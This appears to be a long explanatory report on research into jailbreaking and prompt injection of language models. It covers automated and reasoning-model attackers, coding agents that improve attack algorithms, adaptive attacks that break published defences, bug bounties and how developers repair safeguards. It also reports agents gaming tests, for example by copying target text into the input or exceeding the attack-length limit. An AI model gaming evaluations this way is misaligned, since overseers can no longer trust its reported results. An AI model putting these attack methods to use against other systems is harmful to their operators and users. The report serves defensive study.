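Attackers can't always use the strongest model available, though. Most models trained to follow instructions refuse to write jailbreaks, even when the task is explicitly described as red-teaming, according to *ATTCK-R* (2026). Attackers can remove the safety training from an open-weight model, but they have to get past it in a closed one. A closed model's developer can remove the safety training and use the model to test its own defences, which gives the developer an advantage if closed models are more capable than open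 ones. That advantage isn't secure, because a person can jailbreak a safety-trained model into attacking other models and even copies of itself, as *Jailbreaking to Jailbreak* (Kritz, Robinson and colleagues, 2025) shows.

The formula can also be wrong for particular models, because an exam score is only a rough guide to skill at attack or defence. Four early Llama models resisted far more capable attackers than the trend predicted. Panfilov and colleagues suspect the cause was unusually heavy safety training, and note that the Llama 2 models also tended to refuse harmless requests. Later Llama models followed the trend.

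Specialised training can make an attacker much better than its exam score suggests. Panfilov and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and Yin and colleagues' small attacker is an example, although it carried out prompt injections rather than jailbreaks. The forecast that people will become less effective red-teamers once models surpass them depends on the same exam score and on the assumption that today's attack methods will remain representative.

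### Models that attack without a fixed method

Panfilov and colleagues' attackers followed procedures that people had designed. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) used four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, as attackers. They gave each one written instructions to jailbreak a target and then did not intervene. Each attacker planned its own approach and held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets about each of 70 harmful requests.

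The study's overall success rate is 97.14%, or 68 of the 70 requests. It counts a request as successful if any of the four attackers got the most harmful grade of answer from any of the nine targets, so each request had 36 chances to succeed. The figures for individual targets are more informative. DeepSeek-V3 gave at least one attacker such an answer on 90% of requests, GPT-4o on 61%, and Claude 4 Sonnet on only 2.86%, or two requests. The conversations made a difference, because no target gave such an answer to more than about 4% of the requests when the researchers asked directly.

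The attackers also varied. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on 90% of requests against at least one target, while Qwen3 235B succeeded on only 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its plan to the target, or lost track of its role and tried to prevent the jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped once it had obtained a harmful answer, while Grok 3 Mini kept prompting for more detail.

All of these models are now old, so the success rates are weak evidence about current ones. The attacker's small workload is the more lasting result. Someone with no technical expertise could write one set of instructions and leave a model to conduct thousands of conversations, so human labour no longer limits the number of tries.

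### Coding agents that improve the algorithms

In the attacks so far, people designed the search and a program ran it. *Claudini* (2026) also automates part of the design. It gave coding agents, such as Claude Code running Claude Opus 4.6, a library of more than 30 published attack methods related to GCG, along with their results. In each cycle, the agent studied the existing results, wrote a new search algorithm, ran it with a fixed amount of computing power and used the outcome to plan the next version. A typical run had 100 such experiments.

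The first test targeted GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The agent developed its algorithms against one harmful question, and the researchers tested them on 40 others about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The best algorithms from two separate runs got past the classifier on 75% and 80% of the questions, compared with 47.5% for the best published method.

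In the second test, the agents developed algorithms for the artificial task of making three small models output random sequences of tokens. The researchers then used the algorithms for prompt injection against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a different model that Meta had trained to resist it. The best algorithms succeeded every time, while the best published method reached 82% even after automatic tuning. The injections only had to make the model output a single word, which is much easier than getting detailed help with a weapon. Still, the agents had never worked on that model or on prompt injection, so they had found better ways to search and not just a weakness in one target.

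The table compares the agents on the artificial task. The loss measures how unlikely the model is to output the text that the attack is meant to force, so a lower loss means a stronger attack.

| Source of the algorithm | Loss on new random sequences |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.24 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 2.10 |
| Best published method, automatically tuned | 2.45 |
| GLM-5.1 | 3.64 |
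| Best published method, untuned | 4.02 |

Kimi and Opus were effectively tied, since the difference between them was smaller than the variation between sequences. The table leaves out one GPT-5.5 entry with a loss of 0.04. That agent had found it could copy the desired text into the input, which beat the benchmark without improving the search, and the researchers told it to stop. Opus also began to game the test in one run, for example by lengthening the attack string beyond the allowed limit.

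The agents depended heavily on earlier human work. When the researchers gave Opus only GCG and internet access, its best loss during development was 2.12, compared with 0.12 when it had the full library. The 2.12 was still better than the 3.78 that the best untuned published method achieved on the same sequences. Without the library, GPT-5.5's loss rose from 1.06 to 6.03, and it mostly kept adjusting GCG's settings. Even with the library, the agents made most of their progress by combining and tuning known methods. *Claudini* found no fundamentally new kind of attack, but suggests that this may reflect how the researchers set up the agents' work.

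Like GCG, these algorithms need the target's gradients, so only the developer can run them directly on a closed model.

### Why most successes come early

Automation lets an attacker make more attempts, but several studies have found that an attacker gains little from continuing a search for longer. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* tested the TAP attack, using an open-weight Qwen model with its safety training removed as the attacker and allowing at most three rounds to revise prompts. TAP succeeded on 8.5% of 7,826 harmful requests against Claude Opus 4.8 and 5.0% against Claude Fable 5. On Fable 5, 247 of the 477 successes in the breakdown by round came in the first round, and far fewer came in the third.

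Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 largely because it more often returned nothing. It replied to 56% of attempts, while Opus 4.8 replied to 91%. Among attempts that got a reply, TAP's success rates were almost equal, at 9.7% for Fable 5 and 10.1% for Opus 4.8.

Franco later tested Claude Fable 5.1, where search helped the attacker even less. A single persuasive rewrite, made without feedback from the target, succeeded on 7.6% of requests, and TAP succeeded on 8.8%. The comparison with the earlier Claude models is inexact because the attacker was a newer Qwen model. None of these tests included the filters and monitoring that surround a deployed model, which would probably have lowered all the figures.

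Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues measured the effect of a larger budget. In their method, a small language model writes a simulated conversation that ends in the harmful request, and a judge scores the target's answer from 0 to 5. Higher-scoring conversations are more likely to be used as examples for later ones. The table gives the percentage of 50 HarmBench requests that received at least one answer that scored 5.

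| Target | After 10 tries | After 50 tries | After 100 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 62% | 88% | 94% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48% | 78% | 90% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 36% | 68% | 90% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 28% | 46% | 72% |

Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues conclude that most gains come early and that large budgets are often inefficient. This fits Qwen3 8B, where the last 50 tries added only six percentage points, but not gpt-oss-120b, the most resistant target, where the last 50 tries added 26 points and the 40 before them added 18. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain because there were only 50 requests, so 26 points represents 13 requests. But there is no sign that the gains had stopped by 100 tries.

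Some of these attacks also worked on other models. The researchers took 40 of the most harmful attacks they had found on gpt-oss-120b and sent them unchanged to closed models. They worked 70% of the time on GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but only 17.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.7 and 15% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. (These figures count scores of 4 and 5 as successes.)

Early successes are consistent with Hughes and colleagues' finding that successes kept accumulating over thousands of random tries. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first 100 of their 10,000 tries produced more than half of the successes. Later tries added less and less individually, but together the remaining 9,900 nearly doubled the total.

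A short study can miss this, as in the earlier example of three equal groups of requests whose chances of success per try ranged from one in 10 to one in 100,000. The first ten tries would succeed on about 22% of all requests, the next ten on another 8% and the ten after that on another 3%, nearly all of them from the easiest group. Someone who stopped after those 30 tries would think the attack had nearly reached its limit at 33%, but it would reach about 70% after 10,000 tries.

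Each revision of a prompt builds on the one before, so if the basic idea is hopeless, the tenth version will probably fail too. Random variations and fresh prompts don't depend on earlier failures in this way, so an attacker whose revisions have stopped helping can still gain by starting a new search, and an automated attacker can start thousands. Franco's TAP searches made at most a few dozen tries per request, too few to show what thousands of fresh starts would find.

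## Why do defences that pass their tests fail against attackers who adapt?

Researchers usually test a new defence against attacks that others have already published, and many report attack success rates near zero. The defence often fails when someone then designs an attack specifically for it. Image-recognition researchers saw the same pattern several years before ChatGPT.

An adversarial example is an image with changes too small for a person to notice that make a classifier misidentify it. Attackers usually find one by calculating how each pixel affects the classifier's error, nudging every pixel in the direction that increases the error, and repeating. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven of them made this calculation useless, for example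 by adding randomness or a processing step with no slope to follow. These defences looked robust because the standard attack failed, but the misleading images still existed. The researchers found them by averaging over the randomness or by using a smooth approximation of the processing step. They got past six of the seven defences completely and the other one partly.

Those defences had reduced what an attacker learned from each try without removing the weakness. Athalye and colleagues list signs that a test has missed a weakness in this way. One is that an attack with less information about the classifier does better than one with more. Another is that an attack sometimes fails even when it can change the image without limit, which means the attack is flawed.

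The share of image-recognition defences tested with adaptive attacks then rose from almost none in 2017 to nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020). Tramèr and colleagues still broke all 13 of the recent defences they examined, using simpler attacks than those in the original papers. Designers had often tested a new defence with an attack that had beaten an earlier one, without changing the attack to suit the new defence. No single attack worked on all 13, and Tramèr and colleagues concluded that people have to tailor adaptive attacks by hand.

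Simple tailored attacks also worked on the leading chat models of 2024. In *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025) got harmful answers to all 50 of their test requests from GPT-4o, several Llama models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, as judged by GPT-4. They wrote a prompt for each model or model family. If they could see the model's output scores, they usually added a short string of tokens, changed it at random up to 10,000 times, and kept the changes that made the model more likely to start its reply by agreeing. Anthropic doesn't provide these scores for Claude models, so they exploited a feature of its programming interface instead.

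Tailoring the attack made a large difference on Llama 2 7B. The written prompt alone never worked. Adding the random search raised the success rate to 50%, and starting each search from a string that had worked on an easier request raised it to 100%. Earlier studies had reported success rates of 4% for TAP, 10% for PAIR and 54% for GCG on the same model. A different kind of prompt succeeded on every request against R2D2, a model trained to resist GCG.

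### Twelve defences and four kinds of attacker

*The Attacker Moves Second* applied the same approach to 12 published defences. Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, released it in October 2025 and published it at the USENIX Security conference in 2026. The defences fall into four groups:

- **Prompting** (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO) adds instructions or markers to the model's input.
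- **Training** (Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign) teaches the model to resist examples of attacks.
- **Filtering** (Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor) puts a separate detector around the model.
- **Secret knowledge** (Data Sentinel and MELON) runs a hidden check that the attacker isn't supposed to know about.

Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker, choosing those they thought most likely to work on each defence. The first followed gradients, as GCG does. The second was a language model that they trained by reinforcement learning, after giving it the original paper's description of the defence. The third used Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite promising attempts, with at most 800 queries to the target per test case. The fourth was a competition with more than 500 human participants and $20,000 in prizes.

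The attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero. The reinforcement-learning attacker reached 98% against RPO and 100% against Circuit Breakers on HarmBench. Best-of-N's random changes had done much worse against a model with circuit breakers.

The researchers tested only these two of the 12 defences against jailbreaks. They tested the others against prompt injections, mostly in AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI assistant does office tasks and the attacker plants text in the material the assistant reads. The table compares AgentDojo's fixed attack template with the search that used Gemini to rewrite attempts. The last column counts only cases where the search succeeded.

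| Defence | Target model | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| None | GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21% | 95% | 14 |
| Model Armor | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| MELON | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 89% | 20 |
| PIGuard | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| MetaSecAlign | Llama 3.3 70B, retrained | 2% as published, 5% when rerun | 96% | 37 |

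GPT-5 Mini resisted every static attack without any defence. A researcher who added a useless defence would also have measured a 0% attack success rate, and could easily have credited the defence.

PIGuard is a partial exception, but Gemini 2.5 Pro completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with it, compared with 74% without a defence. Nasr and colleagues doubt that detectors like this would keep even their modest protection if they were tuned to keep false alarms at an acceptable level.

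Knowing how a defence works helped the attacker but wasn't essential. The defence MELON runs the assistant a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the assistant takes the same action both times, MELON attributes the action to planted text. On Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded in 76% of cases without a description of how MELON works and in 95% with one.

A short test can also end before the attacker has learned anything useful. Against Data Sentinel, the reinforcement-learning attacker scored badly at first, then found a few prompts that partly worked and quickly improved them. A tester who stopped in the early rounds would have concluded that the defence was sound.

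### Human attackers and automated search

The researchers could compare people with the automated search on 29 combinations of task, model and defence. The search succeeded on 69% of them within 800 queries, while at least one person succeeded on each of the 29.

The 100% comes from counting hundreds of people as a single attacker, so it doesn't mean that a typical person is better than the search. If 100 people each have a 5% chance of breaking a defence, the chance that at least one does is 99.4%. Only three people tried all 29 cases. The best succeeded on 75%, and the search beat the other two. The search had only one run per case, and Nasr and colleagues expect that several independent runs would have done considerably better. Still, the crowd is the better model of what a public service faces, because the service's users share what they find.

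People broke even defences that blocked nearly all of their submissions. On one task against Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON cut the success rate of submissions from 11.1% to 0.4%, but this is of limited use if people can keep submitting.

A larger competition produced the same pattern on newer models. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, He and Zharmagambetov (2026) report that 464 people made 272,000 attempts to divert 13 leading models as they used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. About 3% of the attempts worked, with success rates ranging from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and every model failed at least once. Gray Swan, the company behind the competition, now repeats it regularly, and the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists four rounds between April and August 2026.

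### Why the static tests misled

A static test measures how well a defence handles attacks that its designers could already study. The designers often use such attacks to build the defence, by training on them or by adjusting a prompt until it blocks them, so a good score may only show that the defence can block those particular attacks. In most uses of machine learning, a system that has learned its examples too closely is still useful on ordinary cases that resemble them, but an attacker looks for cases that don't.

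In an extreme example from *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026), a filter that blocks improbable text stopped all 100 harmful requests that carried a known gibberish suffix. At the same setting, it stopped none of the 100 when a search assembled the prompts from fluent sentences.

Fixed lists of attacks also mislead because many attacks work only on the model they were developed on. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026), in *Adaptive Adversaries*, recorded 62 successful attacks on three leading models and replayed each one several times. The attacks worked again in 67% of trials on the original model but in only 12% on the other two. Attacks developed on GPT-5.4 usually worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro (26 of 36 trials), while those developed on Gemini rarely worked on GPT-5.4 (6 of 114). A list of attacks developed on weaker models can therefore make a stronger one look almost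 invulnerable.

Other researchers have found the same gap between static and adaptive tests, though it is not always as wide. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) tested PIGuard, MELON and MetaSecAlign on a small Qwen model. Static attacks had low success rates against all three defences, while adaptive attacks succeeded up to 50% of the time.

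Adaptive attacks don't always do better than static ones. In *AutoDojo* (2026), another prompt-injection benchmark, the adaptive search sometimes had a lower success rate than the static attack, mostly on defences that were weak anyway. The search had to produce something new, whereas a real attacker could reuse the old attack if it worked. A tester should therefore run both and count the better result for the attacker in each case.

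Automatic judges also introduce errors. In one experiment, Nasr and colleagues' reinforcement-learning attacker learned to get high scores by exploiting a quirk in the scoring without defeating the defence, so the team checked successful attacks by hand. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of four automatic judges with human ratings of answers that attacks had drawn from four open-weight models. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. In one comparison, Best-of-N looked like the strongest attack, but it was the weakest after the researchers corrected for false successes.

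Such errors make a defence look worse than it is, but automatic judges can also make it look better. Alotaibi and Ahmed had one person label 618 answers, most of them hard to judge, without seeing the automatic verdicts. The person labelled 494 of them harmful, compared with 402 for the automatic judges.

Judging errors are unlikely to explain the gap between 2% and 96% for MetaSecAlign. AgentDojo mainly tests whether the assistant carried out the attacker's task, such as sending a particular email, and a program can check this without deciding whether text is harmful.

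### What changes when the attacker can read the replies

Jain and colleagues' benchmark, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, separates the effect of making more attempts from the effect of learning from them. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both attacker and defender in 21 scenarios, such as assessing a supplier or drafting replies to customers. The attacker tried to make the defender break a rule of its task, for example by revealing a password. The attacker had up to 15 rounds and could see all its earlier attempts and the replies, while the defender started afresh each time.

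| Defender | ASR after one round | ASR after up to 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

The conference abstract gave a range of 8.3% to 19.0% after 15 rounds, which a later version of the paper revised to the figures above. The success rate was still rising at round 15, so it could have gone higher with more rounds.

The researchers ran a smaller experiment on three scenarios to find out whether the attacker was learning or just getting more chances. Both kinds of attacker had 15 tries, but those that could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 contests, while those that couldn't won none of 36. With so few contests, the true win rate without memory could still be nearly 10%, but the difference is too large to attribute to chance.

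By contrast, Hu and colleagues' small attacker model did better with fresh prompts than with revised ones, probably because it was much less capable than the models in this benchmark.

Memory also helped the defender in another experiment, where the attacker won 57% of contests against a defender that started afresh each round and 31% against one that remembered the conversation. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) points out that most published defences retain nothing from the attacks they meet, so only the attacker learns over repeated attempts. A chatbot can remember earlier messages in the same conversation, but an attacker can avoid this by opening a new one, unless the service links conversations from the same account.

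A simple change to a defence can help much more in some scenarios than in others. Jain and colleagues added a paragraph to the defender's instructions telling it to distrust later text that contradicted the main task. Across six scenarios, the attacker's success rate fell from 41% to 26%. It fell to zero in two scenarios that relied on a false claim of authority, but did not change in the scenario about revealing a password, where the attacker won 18 of 45 contests both with and without the paragraph.

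### Does this apply to a commercial service?

Although Nasr and colleagues put no practical limit on the attacker's computing power, most successful searches in AgentDojo needed few queries. The median was between 13 and 110 for every pairing of model and defence. Someone with $100 and a weekend could easily run that many, though they would also have to pay for the model that writes the attacks.

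The attackers' other advantages may matter more. When the search attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict, and the score showed when a failed attempt had come close. The human participants watched the assistant's reasoning and actions as they happened, and nobody risked losing an account. A company can withhold the scores and the reasoning and ban people who keep trying, and the study doesn't show how many of the attacks would still have worked against these measures.

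The filters were also modest. Three of the four were small classifiers built on BERT, an early language model, and only Google's Model Armor was a closed commercial product. The researchers also left out a family of defences that plan an assistant's actions before it reads any untrusted text, because most of the study's attacks would certainly have failed against them. These defences limit what the assistant can do and address prompt injection, not jailbreaks. But without them, the study doesn't show that every known defence fails.

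The study's biggest gap on jailbreaks is that it never tested a classifier against them. It tested all four filters on prompt injections, where the attacker may only want the assistant to send an email, and neither the planted text nor the email need look suspicious. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whatever prompt produced them, so a classifier that reads the model's output has something definite to look for. That should make detection easier, but the study didn't measure by how much.

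The researchers attacked MetaSecAlign paired with each of seven other defences, but not a full set of layers. The search still succeeded in 64% to 99% of cases, compared with 96% for MetaSecAlign alone. PIGuard lowered the success rate the most, to 64%. Model Armor and MELON also helped somewhat, but the other four made almost no difference.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a stack of seven safeguards around Vicuna 7B, an old and weakly protected open-weight model. Their attack, which searches for fluent prompts, succeeded on 74% of harmful requests without safeguards and on about 2% with all seven. One safeguard, a classifier with 8 billion parameters that reads both the request and the answer, cut the rate to 3% by itself. The other six together cut it only to 57%, though the rate calculated by combining their separate test results was 47%. A developer who tests each layer separately and combines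 the results may therefore overestimate how well the full stack works.

The full stack was also unusable because it refused 83% of one set of 100 harmless requests and 99.5% of another set of 400. The model without safeguards refused 8% and 16%. Commercial services can't refuse as many ordinary requests as the full stack did, so their layers have to be either more accurate or more permissive.

The strongest layer also looked weaker when the attack changed. Alotaibi and Ahmed replaced the search with a language model that rewrote its own prompts and had a thirtieth of the search's budget. The new attack got past the 8-billion-parameter classifier on 19% of requests, compared with 3% for the original search. Passing one adaptive test, even a large one, therefore doesn't show how well a defence will do against a different attacker.

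## How do developers find and repair weaknesses, and how quickly?

A company that runs its own service can change the safeguards after someone has beaten them. How much this helps depends on how quickly the company can learn of a jailbreak and release a lasting repair. Building the repair may take only hours, but noticing the problem can take weeks, as can replacing a safeguard whose basic design is flawed.

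### Finding the weakness

Developers invite some outsiders to attack a system before its release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tested the safeguards against biological misuse in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from May to August 2025. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute tried again. The two teams met about once a week, and the institute sent more than a dozen detailed reports. By the end, the institute needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak, and its attempts set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned an ordinary user who made them.

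These testers had advantages that ordinary attackers lack. OpenAI switched off account bans and let them read its monitoring models' reasoning. In similar work with the institute and its US counterpart, CAISI, Anthropic shared its classifiers' scores so that the testers could learn more from each failed attempt (*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, 2025).

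Government testers can still jailbreak newer products. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the UK institute needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT.

Bounty programmes pay a wider group of people to keep looking for weaknesses. According to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, approved hackers in the company's programme get a free account and try to obtain answers to eight harmful biology questions that the classifiers should block. Software grades how informative the answers are, and Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for a new universal jailbreak and less for narrower ones. More than 100 people took part in an average month. Anthropic can watch all their attempts and train on them, so it also learns from people who never finish a jailbreak.

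The payment for reporting a jailbreak has to compete with what the jailbreak is worth to somebody else. In Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), the top payment was $26,000, which the company calculated as $520 an hour if a skilled person needs 50 hours. At $45,000, the rate would be $900 an hour, though only for those who succeed. Anthropic also hires firms to monitor black markets, partly to find out whether jailbreaks are worth more than it pays.

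Several developers can share the cost of a public contest. In October 2026, Gray Swan relaunched its Arena, a site where people compete to make AI models break their rules. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI put up $300,000 in prizes for the accompanying contest, which is about indirect prompt injection, not jailbreaks. Gray Swan also runs private contests for developers, with vetted participants who sign confidentiality agreements.

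When the Arena opened in September 2024, people broke some models within minutes and could usually break even the best-protected ones within about a day. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that models have since become much more robust and that attacking today's AI agents takes more technical skill, so fewer people are able and willing to do it. If fewer people can compete, a developer gets fewer attempts for the same prize money.

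Developers can also look for jailbreaks in live traffic. A classifier that reviews conversations afterwards can be slower and more thorough than one that has to decide while the user waits. In May 2025, Anthropic planned to use such classifiers to spot jailbreaks. By February 2026, it had made this a lower priority for its chemical and biological safeguards because the results weren't actionable enough. It later listed offline monitoring among Claude Fable 5's safeguards against hacking.

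That leaves the company more dependent on people who choose to report what they find. As of February 2026, Anthropic knew of no public universal jailbreak of the classifiers it had launched in May 2025. The firms it hired had found none in private forums either, but Anthropic acknowledged that they might have failed to get into the right ones.

### Automating the developer's own attacks

Developers can automate some of the search for weaknesses. Before the May 2025 release, Anthropic applied known jailbreak techniques to 25 harmful biology questions to produce about 10,000 test cases. Its new classifiers blocked 99.7% of them. Anthropic also replayed attacks that had extracted detailed answers in an earlier bounty programme. The new classifiers stopped 98.3% of these, compared with 93.1% for an older system that had withstood thousands of hours of human attacks. Both tests are static, so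 they mainly check that old weaknesses haven't come back.

The government testers who worked with Anthropic built a program that looks for new attacks by improving an existing one step by step. It turned a weak jailbreak of the company's safeguards into an effective universal one, which Anthropic then used to improve the safeguards.

Developers can use reinforcement learning to find and repair weaknesses in a continuous loop. The developer trains an attacker model against its current safeguards, retrains the safeguards on the attacks that worked, and then trains the attacker again against the improved version. A developer is well placed to run this loop because it can give its attacker the classifier's scores and doesn't risk being banned. Nasr and colleagues used an attacker trained with reinforcement learning against published defences.

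An attacker facing a strong safeguard may have to practise on weaker targets first, as Yin and colleagues' attacker did. Anthropic similarly gave its government testers a range of systems, from unprotected to fully protected, so that they could develop an attack in stages.

An attacker model rewarded only for success tends to repeat whatever works, so the safeguards may learn to stop one trick very well and others hardly at all. People with different backgrounds help find the attacks it misses. Anthropic relies on public bounties for many varied reports, and on specialist teams for attacks that require deep technical knowledge.

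### Reproducing and repairing it

After receiving a report, the developer has to reproduce the jailbreak on the currently deployed system. This can fail even when the report is accurate. If a prompt works only 30% of the time, as the average successful Best-of-N prompt does, three reruns will all fail about a third of the time.

The developer also has to judge how general the method is and how useful the answers are. Anthropic bases its choice of repair on these judgements, on whether the method is public, and on how much the repair would burden the company and its legitimate users.

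After the UK institute's reports, OpenAI changed its products, corrected how its systems enforced its policies, and retrained classifiers. Some of the product changes closed routes by which harmful material could get in or out without triggering moderation. Banning the person who found a jailbreak is quicker than any of these repairs, but the jailbreak still works for everyone else.

Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, were the first to describe how a developer could retrain its safeguards after seeing only a few attacks. They proposed this as an alternative to a defence that never fails, which they thought might be impossible. When the developer notices a successful jailbreak, it gives the example to a language model. The model summarises the trick and writes similar prompts for other harmful requests, up to 1,000 for each kind of attack. The developer then uses these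 variants and harmless prompts to update its defence.

Peng and colleagues compared five ways of using the variants:

- retraining the classifier that reads users' prompts
- training a simpler classifier on numerical summaries of the prompts
- writing filters that look for particular patterns of text
- showing the existing classifier the most similar known attacks each time it reads a prompt
- adding protective text to the user's prompt

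The researchers tested these defenses on three models, including GPT-4o, against six kinds of attack. Retraining the prompt classifier worked best. With one example of each kind of attack, it cut the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by a factor of more than 240, and that of altered versions, such as the same trick with a different cipher, by a factor of more than 15. The text filters also did well on attacks of the same kind but much worse on altered ones.

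The variants accounted for much of the improvement. Attacks succeeded 12% of the time on average when the researchers retrained the classifier on the single examples alone, and about 1.3% of the time when they used 1,000 variants of each. The retrained classifier refused only slightly more ordinary requests than before, although this may be partly because its training data included harmless conversations from the same collection as the test requests.

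This experiment used altered attacks that were fixed in advance, so nobody searched for a way around the retrained classifier. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who know how the system updates itself might design attacks to exploit it. The method also can't start until the developer notices an attack. The experiment assumes that the developer can identify harmful answers after sending them, but even then the first users of a jailbreak get what they asked for. Peng and colleagues therefore consider rapid response inadequate on its own where a single answer could do great harm.

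Anthropic later tried the method on about 16,000 prompts from people who had attacked an early version of its classifiers. It divided the prompts by date, trained on variants of the earlier half and tested on the later half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%. This test is more realistic than one that uses attacks researchers generated for a benchmark, because the later prompts include new ideas people had in the meantime. But those people were attacking the old classifier, not the retrained one. Even at a 0.53% success rate, a persistent attacker would have a 63% chance of succeeding within about 190 tries if each try were independent.

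### Testing the repair and releasing it

Creating the new classifier is the quickest part. The table gives Anthropic's estimates from May 2025.

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Create a new classifier from observed attacks | 30–40 minutes |
| Evaluate it | 1–2 hours |
| Put it into service | Sometimes days more |
| Complete a repair that only adjusts the classifiers | Often 1–10 days |
| Develop a new kind of defence or change the architecture | Weeks to months |

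The evaluation has to check for needless refusals as well as for attacks. In Anthropic's test, retraining the classifier raised the share of harmless graduate-level biology questions it blocked from 17.9% to 21.5%. Anthropic expected that adding more harmless biology to the training data would correct this. Those questions are much closer to the forbidden subjects than most of what users ask. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that a later Anthropic system refused 0.05% of real traffic. A developer needs to measure refusals both on specialist questions and on real traffic, because a repair that hardly changes the overall refusal rate may still make the model much less useful to biologists.

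Some repairs are meant only to reduce refusals. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards* describes a post-launch update that made the classifier block far fewer harmless biology requests.

Large changes need longer tests. Anthropic generally runs a dedicated bounty before it replaces a classifier system, to check that the new one isn't easier to break. It also sends identical test prompts to each cloud platform that offers its models, because a weakness stays open on any platform that lacks the repair.

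How long a repair takes depends heavily on the kind of flaw. CAISI found two conventional security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and combined them with a prompt injection to take over a user's session, which worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Engineers can sometimes break such a chain by correcting one faulty piece of software, whereas retraining a classifier shifts an imprecise line between what it blocks and what it allows, and may change how it handles other inputs. Working with the government testers, Anthropic patched some weaknesses directly, but one universal jailbreak led it to restructure its safeguards to address the whole class of attack.

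Anthropic's estimates may have been optimistic. In February 2026, the company said it had fixed all but the most recent of the jailbreaks reported through its bounty programme and by outside testers, but that the fixes had taken longer than it had hoped.

### How often does some jailbreak work?

A simple model shows how much the speed of repair matters. Suppose new jailbreaks appear at random at an average rate of λ a day, and each works for τ days. At any moment, at least one works if at least one has appeared in the last τ days. The average number that appear in such a period is λτ. If they appear independently, the number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance that there are none is e^(−λτ). The share of the time when at least one jailbreak works is therefore

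1 − e^(−λτ)

An unbroken period with at least one working jailbreak lasts (e^(λτ) − 1)/λ on average. The table applies both formulas, counting a month as 30 days.

| New jailbreaks | How long each works | Share of time with at least one | Average unbroken period |
|---|---|---|---|
| One a month | 3 days | 10% | 3 days |
| One a month | 10 days | 28% | 12 days |
| One a month | 30 days | 63% | 52 days |
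| Ten a month | 3 days | 63% | 5 days |

The share of time during which some jailbreak works depends only on λτ, the rate of discovery multiplied by the repair time. If automated attackers find jailbreaks ten times as fast, the developer has to repair them ten times as fast to keep that share the same. Quick repair is still worthwhile because it shortens the periods in which an attacker can work without interruption. With one jailbreak a month and slow repairs, an attacker could work uninterrupted for weeks. With ten a month and repairs ten times as fast, some jailbreak works for the same share of the time, but the attacker has to keep finding or obtaining new ones.

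The formulas also hold when repair times vary, with τ as the average, and a few slow repairs can raise that average a lot. If nine jailbreaks in ten take three days to repair and the tenth takes sixty, the average is 8.7 days. With one new jailbreak a month, a working jailbreak would then exist 25% of the time, compared with 10% if every repair took three days.

The time τ starts when an attacker can first use the jailbreak, not when the developer learns of it. The gap between the two can be long, as it was in a security incident at Anthropic that didn't involve a jailbreak. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few contractors exploited a flaw to use models outside their assigned work, including the powerful Mythos Preview. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it from an outside tip, but the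 route had already been open for several weeks, so halving the 90 minutes would have barely shortened the total exposure.

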